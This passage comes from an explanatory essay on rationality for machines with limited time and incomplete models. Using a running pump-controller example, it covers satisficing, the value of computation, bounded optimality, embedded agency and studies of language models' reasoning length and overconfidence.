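Still, a step towards the ideal can make a machine's decisions worse. Suppose one pump in five in a factory is cracked, and a machine gives a credence of 0.2 to a pump being cracked and 0.9 to it not being cracked. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.1. If the machine puts them into the usual formula, running the pump scores −20 and shutting it down scores −16.5, so it shuts the pump down, which is the right choice. A programmer then lowers 0.2 to 0.1, which makes the credences coherent and protects the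 machine from Dutch books. Running the pump now scores −10 and shutting it down scores −15, so the machine keeps it running, and the average loss rises from 15 to 20 per pump.

An unreachable ideal can therefore be a good standard for judging a machine's choices, if we measure how much less expected utility they have than the best choices available, using credences that fit the evidence. But it is a poor set of instructions, because a machine that follows only some of them may do worse than one that follows none. It also does not help a machine decide how much of its limited time to spend calculating before it acts.

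## What is rational for a machine with limited time?

Calculating takes time, and the world keeps changing while a machine calculates. A slow, correct answer can be less useful than a quick, rough one, so a machine needs a way to decide when to stop thinking. In the 1950s Herbert Simon suggested that an agent should stop as soon as it finds an option that is good enough. I. J. Good later kept the aim of maximising expected utility but took into account the time and effort spent thinking. Stuart Russell went on to judge a machine's whole program instead of its separate decisions.

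### Looking for something good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) wanted to replace the "economic man" of traditional theory with an agent that has the information and computing power of a real organism. Economic man can rank every outcome and calculate the best option. Simon's agent only divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, examines its options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one. Simon called the dividing line an aspiration level, and a year later he named the method satisficing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, his better-known term "bounded rationality" dates from 1957 and now covers a wide range of theories.

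One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 or more as acceptable. A rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but it can still make sense to treat both as satisfactory, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

In an appendix, Simon worked out the best price to hold out for. On any day, it equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and choosing well afterwards. Suppose there are three days, and each brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day the seller has to take whatever comes, which averages $15,000. On the second day the seller should therefore refuse $12,000, so a seller who waits until then can expect $16,000 on average. On the first day, then, the seller should accept only $18,000.

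This calculation requires almost complete information about future offers. Simon's more realistic seller starts with a high price, sees what offers come in, and adjusts the price without calculating probabilities. More generally, he suggested that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so the search usually ends.

Satisficing, which here means looking for a good move instead of the best one, can save an enormous amount of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions, each with about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves (eight by each player). He looked for a clearly winning line and dropped a move when he found a good reply to it, which meant he could examine fewer than a hundred lines.

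The method's weakness is that it gives little guidance on where to set the level. A pump controller set to accept anything above −18 would shut the pump down for −15 without checking whether a short calculation could have done better. Simon knew that one could calculate how long to keep searching by measuring the advantages and disadvantages of further search, but his main argument was that organisms generally cannot measure them.

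### The value of a computation

Good thought an agent should take these costs into account as well as it can. In 1971 he contrasted ordinary expected utility maximisation, or Type I rationality, with Type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote this definition and make it more precise. Russell had already worked with Eric Wefald on how to estimate what a single computation is worth:

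value of a computation = expected utility of choosing after it − expected utility of choosing now − cost of the delay

Suppose the pump controller has a recording of the pump's vibrations but needs to run a simulation to interpret it. The simulation is as reliable as the sensor in the earlier example, so following its result raises the expected utility from −15 to about −5.9, before accounting for delay. It is therefore worth running if the delay lowers utility by less than about 9.1. If each minute of delay lowers utility by 1, a five-minute simulation raises expected utility by about 4.1 overall, and a ten-minute one lowers it by about 0.9.

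A computation that cannot change the choice is worthless, however accurate it is. At the newer plant, where one pump in a hundred has a crack, the controller should keep the pump running whatever the simulation indicates. But suppose it could also run a different kind of simulation, equally reliable and with independent errors. If both indicated a crack, its credence in a crack would be 0.45 and it should shut the pump down. Together the two simulations are worth 0.54 per pump before subtracting the loss from delay, although each is worth nothing alone. A machine that valued its computations one at a time would therefore run neither. To value them correctly, it has to consider sequences of computations, and there can be very many of these.

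Only delay can make the value of a computation negative for an agent that uses the results properly. In 1967, Good proved that free information never lowers such an agent's expected utility, because the agent can always make the choice it would have made without the information.

The formula also requires uncertainty about what a computation will return, which the standard probability axioms rule out. The recording and the program together determine what the simulation will print, so a logically omniscient agent would already be certain of the result, and no computation would have any value to it. A real controller has to treat the result as uncertain. It can estimate the probabilities from experience, for example from the fact that 26% of past simulations indicated a crack.

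### Four standards for one pump

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards of rationality, and the controller can satisfy one without satisfying another. Suppose it can run either the quick five-minute simulation above or a full simulation that takes an hour but is always right. The pump is idle while the simulation runs, and each idle minute reduces utility by 1.

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given the information it has. The recording contains enough information to identify the cracked pumps, so this agent would identify them at once. It would shut down only those pumps, 200 in every thousand, at an average cost of 3 per pump. No real controller could do this, because interpreting the recording takes time.

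Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually reach the choice that would have been best when it started. A controller that always runs the full simulation meets this standard. It makes the right choice about every pump, but an hour late, and its expected utility is −63. Shutting down every pump without checking them would do much better. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a calculatively rational chess program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

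Metalevel rationality is their reading of Good's Type II rationality. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of a computation and an action. Here it runs the quick simulation and follows the result, ending up with −10.9. But finding the best combination also takes computation. If the controller spends ten minutes comparing its simulations before each decision, it ends up with −20.9, which is again worse than shutting down immediately.

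A machine is bounded optimal if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program its hardware can run. In this example, the best program runs the quick simulation every time and never stops to compare.

| Standard | What the controller does | Delay in minutes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Makes the right choice immediately | 0 | −3 |
| Calculative | Runs the full simulation | 60 | −63 |
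| Metalevel, including the time to choose | Compares the simulations, then runs the quick one | 15 | −20.9 |
| Bounded optimality | Always runs the quick simulation | 5 | −10.9 |

### Deciding how long to decide

Before spending ten minutes comparing simulations, the controller could calculate whether the comparison is worthwhile, but that calculation would take time too, and so would deciding whether to do it. To end this regress, the controller has to take some step without having shown that it is worth the time. Even Doyle, who wanted to base machine reasoning on economic theory, acknowledged that applying the theory directly requires an impractical amount of information and computation.

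As long as we assess one decision at a time, it is hard to see how an agent could justify using anything less than the best computation. Russell and Subramanian avoid this by changing what they assess. They define the best program for a machine M in a set of environments E as follows:

best program = the program l, among all those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

V is the expected utility of everything that happens when the machine M runs the program l in those environments, including the consequences of any delay. The program has to be the best, but it does not need to calculate V or prove that it is the best, just as a chess opening can be good even if the player learned it by heart.

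At least one program always meets this standard, because a machine can store only a finite number of different programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. It could hold any of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and at least one of them must have the best average result in chess tournaments against human grandmasters. Nobody knows which program that is. It loses games and makes mistakes, but no other program would do better on that computer.

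### What Russell and Subramanian proved

They did prove that one can construct bounded-optimal programs for a very simple kind of machine. The machine has a stock of decision procedures, each of which takes a known time and recommends an action of known average quality. A program is a list of procedures to run in order, and when time runs out, the machine takes the action recommended by the best procedure it has completed. No decision affects later ones.

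With a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each minute of running time subtracts a constant c instead, the best program is the procedure with the highest value of q − ct, where q is its quality and t is its running time in minutes. The quick simulation was the best choice in the earlier example because it scores −5.9 − 5 = −10.9, compared with −15 for shutting down immediately and −63 for the full simulation.

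An uncertain deadline makes the problem harder. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine receives a signal when it arrives. One procedure takes five seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and another takes seven seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The slower one has only a 30% chance of finishing, so its expected quality is 0.21, while the faster one has a 50% chance and an expected quality of 0.25. The machine can also do better by running a quick procedure first, so that it has some answer ready, and then a better one. Russell and Subramanian gave an algorithm that finds the best sequence of procedures, and proved that its running time grows with the square of the number of procedures multiplied by their total running time.

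They tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each zip code before the next letter arrives. When about six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

Another of their theorems covers procedures that the designer has to learn from examples. If each learned procedure is at most 0.02 worse than the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is wrong by at most 0.01, the finished program will very probably be at most 0.04 worse than the best possible.

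A program is no longer exactly optimal if another program does even slightly better. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor would let it match the worst-case results of every other program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. Their example is a program for use when the deadline is unknown. It runs a program designed for a deadline of one second, then others designed for two, four, eight seconds and so on. If another program needs t seconds to reach an answer, this one will have finished a run of at least that length before 4t seconds have passed. On a machine four times as fast, it would finish that run within t seconds, soon enough to match the other program.

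These proofs rest on assumptions that leave out much of what makes decisions difficult. A factory robot's current actions affect its later choices, and one part of its program often needs the results of another. Russell and Subramanian admitted that their agents were very simple and that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve with richer programs. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein agrees and considers it more promising to build machines that reason about how to allocate their own computation. The two approaches are compatible, because the best program for some machines may well spend time deciding what to think about, provided that this takes little computation.

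### Objections to the standard

A program can stop being bounded optimal, without any change to its code, when it runs on a faster processor. If the controller's hardware were sixty times as fast, the full simulation would take one minute and give an expected utility of −4. The quick simulation would take five seconds and give about −6, so the old program would no longer be the best. This seems right to me, just as it is right to expect more of a student who has an hour than of one who has a minute.

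The choice of environments is a more serious problem. Suppose a relay that follows the sensor has to serve pumps from both plants and cannot tell them apart. Following the sensor is best if more than about 5% of the pumps come from the old plant. Otherwise, leaving every pump running is better. Whether the relay counts as rational therefore depends on the share of pumps from the old plant, which is not a property of the relay. Russell and Subramanian let the designer specify the environments and their probabilities, which is reasonable for a mail sorter. For a general-purpose machine, there may be no correct list of environments and probabilities, and the verdict can change with the list, much as AIXI's score depends on the choice of prior.

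Critics can also complain that the standard can be used to excuse any failure. A controller that shuts down every pump loses 4.1 more per pump than it needs to, but it counts as bounded optimal if we suppose its memory has no room for the simulation. But anyone can check how much memory a computer has, and a single better program on the same hardware refutes the excuse. For example, the mail sorter's sequence of networks did better than the single network on the same hardware.

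The complaint has more force when the machine is a brain, because nobody has a list of the programs a brain can run. In 2020 the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a method for such cases, which they called resource-rational analysis:

1. Describe the problem that the mind has to solve.
2. Propose a set of methods it could use, with the cost of each.
3. Work out which method gives the best balance of accuracy and cost.
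4. Compare that method's predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions if the predictions fail, or stop if further work is not worthwhile.

They applied it to anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates too close to whatever number they started from. If people adjust the first number in small steps, and each step takes time, they should stop before they reach the best estimate. They should also adjust less when the penalty for taking time is larger, and more when the penalty for errors is larger. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues varied the two penalties separately in experiments published in 2018, and people's estimates changed as predicted in both cases. This is good evidence for the theory because the results could have contradicted it. But the fifth step still lets researchers explain away a failed prediction, since they can always propose another hidden penalty, so the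 revised theory needs to make new predictions.

Another objection is that the designer may do all the reasoning, since the best program for a simple task may be a fixed rule. Russell and Subramanian accept this. They care first about what an agent does, not "whether it thinks at all". Anyone who takes rationality to be a matter of reasoning will find this unsatisfactory, and bounded optimality gives them no answer. But when situations vary a great deal, no designer can prepare a response to each of them, so the best program will usually have to do some calculating and learning itself.

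The designer faces the regress too, having to find a good program and decide when to stop looking for a better one. The advantage is that the designer searches once, while the program may run many thousands of times. If finding the quick simulation costs 2,000, the savings over shutting down every pump cover that cost after about 490 pumps. Bounded optimality defines success for the designer, but it does not specify how long to search.

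In *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), Besold and Uckelman object to all four standards because each rests on maximising expected utility. They argue that if we judge an agent's actions by utility alone, we cannot distinguish acting rationally from acting ethically, and they would call such agents "ethical" instead. That label is odd, because it would also apply to a machine that efficiently maximises the profits of a fraud. Their stronger point is that people ordinarily mean more by "rational" than consistent preferences and efficient choices, including a connection with giving reasons.

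### How long should a reasoning model think?

Engineers now face Good's problem with reasoning models, large language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step takes time and money. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, and another page of reasoning would raise the chance of getting it right from 0.90 to 0.92. The page is worth writing only if the time and money it takes are worth less than 0.02.

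Early reasoning models often did not account for such limits. In 2024 Xingyu Chen and colleagues reported that one model, QwQ-32B-Preview, produced 13 separate solutions when asked for the sum of 2 and 3. The first solution was already correct, so the other twelve were useful only if there was some reason to doubt it.

Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in the same year that it helps to match the method and amount of computation to the difficulty of the question. Their approach was more than four times as efficient as a standard one that generates many answers and picks the best. But they estimated each question's difficulty by generating 2,048 answers to it, and they left this computation out of their comparison. This is a practical example of the regress, because the approach saves computation overall only if estimating difficulty takes little of it.

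One can instead train the model to stop at the right time. Nicolò De Sabbata, Theodore Sumers and Griffiths (2024) rewarded models for reasoning that made the correct answer more likely and penalised them for its length, using a version of the formula for the value of a computation. The trained models wrote 20–37% less than models using two standard methods, with about the same accuracy. They didn't need to calculate the value of each step while answering, because training had already adjusted how much they wrote. This is close to what Russell and Subramanian recommended, though nobody has proved that the resulting programs are the best their hardware can run.

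More reasoning can also make answers worse. In 2025 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions that included irrelevant details, such as the probability that an apple was of a particular variety. Some models became less accurate as they reasoned longer. A penalty for delay cannot explain this, since the experimenters scored only the answers. By Good's theorem, thinking that carries no penalty should never lower the expected utility of an agent that uses the results properly, so these models were using the results of their reasoning badly. A limit on reasoning length would save time, and it would also improve their scores by compensating for poor reasoning.

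Training also raises the problem of the designer's list of environments. A model learns when to stop from its training questions, most of which have checkable answers. It may learn to stop at the right moment on those questions but still stop much too early on one that resembles none of them.

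## What does a machine need when it cannot list the possibilities?

Using limited time well does not help a machine that has left the real problem off its list. So far the pump has always been either cracked or sound, and the controller has known that these were the only two possibilities. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theorem derives credences and utilities from preferences, meant his theory for decisions already simplified in this way, which he called small worlds. In a large world, nobody can list the possible states and outcomes beforehand.

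Savage's example of a small world is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so these three acts give six outcomes to value. Savage contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who followed the first to its extreme would choose a single plan for their whole life, covering everything that might happen. He thought this ridiculous, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. But he admitted he had no general rule for simplifying a problem, and thought it a matter of judgment and experience.

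### A column missing from the table

Suppose the sensor's cable has come loose, so the sensor stays silent whatever the state of the pump. The controller's table does not include this possibility. The controller takes sixty silent readings and treats their errors as independent. By Bayes' rule, each silence divides its odds of a crack by nine, so the odds start at one to four and end far below one to a trillion. The controller keeps the pump running because it calculates an expected loss of almost zero. But silence from a disconnected sensor carries no information, so the chance of a crack is still 0.2 and the controller should shut the pump down.

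The arithmetic is correct, and more readings would make the controller more confident in its error. Suppose its table had included the loose cable, with a credence of only 0.01. A working sensor gives a false alarm on a sound pump one time in ten, so sixty readings in a row without an alarm would be very unlikely if the cable were connected.

| State | Credence before | Chance of sixty silences | Credence after |
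|---|---|---|---|
| Cable connected, pump sound | 0.792 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| Cable connected, pump cracked | 0.198 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Cable loose, pump sound | 0.008 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Cable loose, pump cracked | 0.002 | 1 | 0.18 |

The controller now has a high credence that the cable is loose, but its credence in a crack is 0.18, which is above the turning point of 0.15, so it shuts the pump down. It could consider a loose cable only because someone had thought to include that possibility. The sensor might also be attached to the wrong pump, or a technician might have switched it to a test mode, and a list of such possibilities has no obvious end.

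### Why "something else" is not enough

A last column for everything the designer has not thought of would complete the list. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. But the controller can't calculate with it until somebody supplies several more numbers.

Suppose the controller gives the catch-all a credence of 0.05 and divides the rest between "cracked" and "sound" as before. To update on sixty silences, it needs their probability if something else is wrong. That probability is 1 if the fault is a loose cable, and 0 if it is a short circuit that keeps the alarm on. The credence in the catch-all ends up anywhere from 0 to 0.97, depending on which number the designer picks.

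The utilities are just as unclear. Before any reading, shutting down is better than running by 5 if the pump can only be cracked or sound. With a 5% chance of something else, running becomes the better choice if its advantage in that unknown case is more than 95. It could be that much better if a hospital turns out to depend on the pump, or much worse if there is a gas leak and the motor gives off sparks. So the best choice may depend entirely on the "something else" column, whose utilities are unknown.

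Bayes' rule still provides one guarantee when the truth is missing from the agent's list of hypotheses, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they model. If the agent starts with a credence of 1/8 in a hypothesis, the probability it assigns to all the evidence together is always at least an eighth of the probability under that hypothesis. The agent therefore cannot predict much worse than its best hypothesis. But that hypothesis may be poor, and the guarantee does not cover actions.

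The agent's credences may not even settle down. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. The agent will be over 99% sure of the 60% hypothesis whenever heads are ahead by twelve, and over 99% sure of the 40% hypothesis whenever tails are ahead by twelve. A fair coin will produce both leads again and again, so the agent will never stop changing its mind and will be nearly certain of something false much of the time.

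### Dennett's robots

Adding columns creates another problem, because a machine does not have time to check everything it could think of. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. The robot knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would also bring the bomb.

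Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They build a third robot that can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore, when the bomb explodes again.

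Dennett called this the frame problem, a name that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had introduced in 1969 for a narrower difficulty in logic. To prove what will be true after an action, a program needs to know what the action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take up to 100,000 statements. In 1991 Raymond Reiter solved many such cases with a single rule for each fact: it is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. This reduces the 100,000 statements to 1,000 rules, but it does not help a robot decide which of the 1,000 facts to think about. Estimating the value of each computation would not help much either, because the third robot would have to make thousands of estimates.

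Large language models have changed the problem considerably. After training, a model given a description of the wagon is likely to write about the bomb without first going through everything it could deduce. Dennett's story is weak evidence of this ability, since it probably appears in the training text. Designers also no longer have to write down thousands of everyday facts about wagons.

But a model's learned sense of relevance can mislead it. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In one, somebody picks kiwis over three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy on the altered problems fell by up to 65%. Later models are much better at mathematics, so the drop may now be smaller, but irrelevant details also misled the reasoning models in the counting experiments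 described earlier. Unlike Dennett's robots, a language model finishes in time, but nobody can be sure it has picked out the right facts, especially in situations unlike its training.

### What a successful machine must have learned

What is relevant often depends on what causes what. Suppose a plant's records show that cracked pumps vibrate and intact ones don't. The records fit equally well whether cracks cause vibration or vibration causes cracks. Engineers then install dampers on new pumps that stop all vibration. If vibration causes cracks, the new pumps won't crack, and the controller should keep them running. If cracks cause vibration, a fifth of the new pumps will still be cracked and nobody will be able to tell which, so the controller should shut them all down. Without the right explanation, the controller can choose correctly only by luck.

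In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general version of this. They measure an agent by its regret, the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. Suppose an agent's regret stays low whenever someone changes any of the variables that affect its utility and tells it about the change. Then, for almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, the agent's choices are enough to work out approximately which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. If the agent always chooses optimally, the reconstruction is exact.

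In the proof, an observer infers the agent's probabilities from the points at which it switches from one choice to another. For example, we could tell the controller that there is a probability q that someone has replaced the pump with a sound one, and that otherwise the pump is unchanged. Suppose the controller switches from shutting down to running when q reaches 0.25. The chance that the original pump is still in place is then 0.75, so the controller's credence in a crack must have been 0.2, because 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, the turning point. An observer who knows the agent's utilities can recover the rest of the model by mixing different changes in this way.

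The theorem applies to agents that make a single decision that does not alter the environment, such as a program that classifies an image. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this condition, which mainly simplifies the proof. More importantly, the theorem does not cover changes that introduce a new variable. A controller could respond perfectly to every change in cracks and vibration and still have no model of what a loose cable would do.

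A second theorem concerns agents that act over many steps. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent machine can do without an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) replied in *General agents contain world models* that an agent cannot do without one if it succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

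Their method again uses either-or choices. Suppose a robot can try to restart a stalled pump, and each attempt works 80% of the time. We give it the goal of making ten attempts, but it must first commit itself to one of two results, that at most k attempts will work or that more than k will. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 7 or lower, and "at most k" when k is 8 or higher. An observer can therefore conclude that the chance of success is about 0.8 without seeing a single attempt. In general, the error of such an estimate is no more than:

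√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest proportion by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06 for goals of 101 steps and about 0.006 for goals of 10,001. Even if the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.008 for the longer goals. Richens and colleagues proved that no such estimate is possible for agents that pursue only immediate results, so a device with one simple task, like the relay, may not need a world model.

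They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition fails if, for example, one mistake can permanently wreck a pump. In their experiment, the agent acted in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although it failed completely at some goals, they could still recover its world model with a low average error.

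Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed several of these assumptions. His agents may choose partly at random, need low regret only on average, and may be unable to see the whole state. He proved that agents that cannot see the whole state need a memory that distinguishes any histories that call for different predictions. For example, if the pump controller gets an alarm followed by silence, the two readings cancel out and its credence in a crack returns to 0.2, so it should shut down. After two silences, its credence is about 0.003, so it should keep running. The latest reading is silence in both cases, so a controller that remembers only that reading will get one of them wrong.

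Nayebi also proved that success of this kind does not require knowledge of what would have happened if the machine had acted differently. Suppose 30% of pumps fail at full speed and 30% fail at half speed. The same pumps might fail at both speeds, or entirely different ones might. The two percentages are enough for a machine to choose a speed well, but not to determine whether a pump that failed at full speed would have lasted at half speed.

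These theorems are better evidence about what a machine has learned than Savage's theorem, which lets us attribute credences and utilities even to an agent that acts at random. They show that a successful agent's choices contain accurate information about the real world. Richens and colleagues add that this does not prove that the agent uses the information to plan, so the theorems do not establish that it reasons. The theorems also assume a set of states and tasks that the mathematician has already specified. As Nayebi points out, no theorem can guarantee that an agent will draw distinctions its tasks never test. An agent may therefore learn an accurate model of a small world and nothing about what lies outside it.

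### A machine inside the world it models

Designers can easily leave the machine itself off the list. Suppose the pump and its controller share a power supply, so shutting down the pump also switches off the controller. The controller then cannot restart the pump and will miss any alarms from the other pumps. The shutdown is still marked as safe in the table because the designers assumed the controller could always restart the pump later.

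Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can think about the whole game without thinking about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, which would also have to include her and the model itself. Most theories of rational choice, including AIXI, describe agents like Alexei, but real machines are in Emmy's position.

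Self-knowledge can even interfere with the calculation of expected utility. Suppose the controller is certain it will shut the pump down, so its credence that it will run the pump is 0. The probability of a good outcome given that it runs the pump is then 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant give a stranger example, in which an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It first searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y", with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, though one would expect it to take the $10.

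1. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".
2. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own system of logic can prove this much.
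5. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Nobody would build this agent. A designer can avoid the trap by treating each action as imposed from outside, much as Richens and Everitt treat changes to the environment. But this approach puts the agent back in Alexei's position, and it leaves out what the agent's choice may reveal about other machines running the same program.

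*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. If two copies of such an agent play a game in which each can cooperate or cheat, each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, so they can cooperate where a causal decision theorist would cheat. The theory gives them an imaginary device called a reflective oracle to stop them from simulating each other forever. The oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it, and answers at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

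A simpler method is to have AIXI treat its own past actions as more data to predict. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) proved that if an adversary picks the actions, the agent may never learn to predict reliably even a world that only copies its last action. They do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever form such a sequence. They also found that a standard adjustment to the prior allows the agent to learn any deterministic world of this kind.

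Even the more successful theory requires the hypotheses to include the true world, with the agent in it. It meets this condition by considering every computable world, which takes unlimited computing power. It offers no method for an agent whose list of hypotheses is incomplete.

### Do models know what they can do?

In practice, a machine may need to know whether it will succeed at a task more than anything else about itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments to test whether models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic know this.

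In the first, they asked each model to estimate the probability that it would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had it attempt them. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most still did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve than to those they could not. Anthropic's Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, but the other two families showed no such trend.

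In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row, and for each it estimated its chance of success before accepting or declining. An accepted task earned the model $1 if it succeeded and cost it $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and repeated the experiment with 512 different sequences. A model that accepted every offer would make nothing on average, as would one that declined every offer. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

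The models' choices have to be judged separately from their estimates. If a model's chance of success is p, accepting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average. Suppose a model gives itself an 80% chance on each of a set of tasks but solves only half of them. By its own estimate, each task is worth 60 cents, so it is right to accept, but it will make nothing.

Barkan and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Each model accepted nearly all the tasks for which its stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined nearly all the others, though the threshold could depend on how much money the model had made so far. The researchers concluded that the models chose approximately rationally given their stated chances, and did badly because those chances were too high.

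I think the evidence for rational choice is weaker than it looks. The researchers picked each threshold after the fact to best fit the decisions. The model also had to state its chance of success and then its decision in a single reply, so it may have made the decision match the number. Any thresholds between 0% and 100% would have passed the researchers' check that the implied utilities showed every model preferring more money to less. At the threshold, the chance of winning times the value of the next dollar equals the chance of losing times the value of the last one, so if one dollar has a positive value, they all do.

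The evidence about accuracy is more direct, because the researchers could count how often each model succeeded. Some models became more careful after a series of failures. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Its stated chances of success fell much less, and it became no better at telling which tasks it could do, so it gained mainly by being more cautious about the risks it had already stated. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many offers and made almost nothing. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, even though they could do only half the tasks.

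The third experiment used 499 longer software repairs, each allowing up to 70 commands. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the models to judge their chances better as they became familiar with a task. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may judge themselves more accurately. In the first two experiments, the researchers also turned off hidden reasoning, because a model could have used it to solve the task before giving its estimate.

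Overconfidence of this kind may partly be a small-world error. A model that estimates its chances of success from the difficulties it can foresee will leave out the ones it can't. The experiments did not test this explanation, but it would fit the finding that some models grow more confident while working on tasks they go on to fail.

### The case for simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a machine that cannot list the possibilities may do better by calculating less. He thinks complex methods work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, such as chess. When conditions keep changing, a simple rule that ignores most of the information often predicts better.

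One of his favourite examples comes from finance. The simplest way to invest in N assets is to put an equal share in each. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this with 14 methods that try to calculate the best mix from past prices, and none was consistently better across seven datasets. They estimated that, with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better than equal shares, but the market would not stay the same for that long.

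Statistics explains how ignoring data can help. Suppose one pump in five at a new plant is cracked, and an engineer has fixed the controller's credence that a pump is cracked at 0.25. The squared error of that guess is always 0.05², or 0.0025. If the controller instead estimates the rate from n pumps, its average squared error is 0.16 ÷ n, which is larger than 0.0025 until it has seen 64 pumps. If the plant changes its supplier every fifty pumps, and the crack rate changes too, the controller may never have enough relevant data to beat the fixed guess.

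A Bayesian can reply that the controller should combine the fixed guess and the estimate. After 64 pumps, their average has only half the squared error of either. Similarly, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that two of the best-known simple rules are extreme cases of Bayesian methods that give past data very little weight. Methods in between, which gave the data some weight, usually predicted better than the simple rules. So Bayesian theory can explain why simple rules work, and they do not refute it. But to choose the right weight, a Bayesian needs to know how quickly the world is changing, and in an unstable world that may be as hard to estimate as anything else. Gigerenzer's advice is useful to a designer who has no good estimate of that rate.

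### What the numbers leave out

Benjamin Recht is a computer scientist at Berkeley and the author of *The Irrational Decision* (2026). In a follow-up blog post, *The Rationality of the Language Machines*, he argues that mathematical rationality requires unambiguous language and is meant to exclude whatever nobody can measure. Ordinary language is always ambiguous and changing. He grants that a language model can easily write a program that calculates the best choice, but says most people treat the model as a consultant and act on the text it returns, which he calls "closer to a magic eight ball than to a linear program". He also points out that engineers use mathematical rationality to build these models, by optimising numerical scores, even though the models themselves are not mathematically rational.

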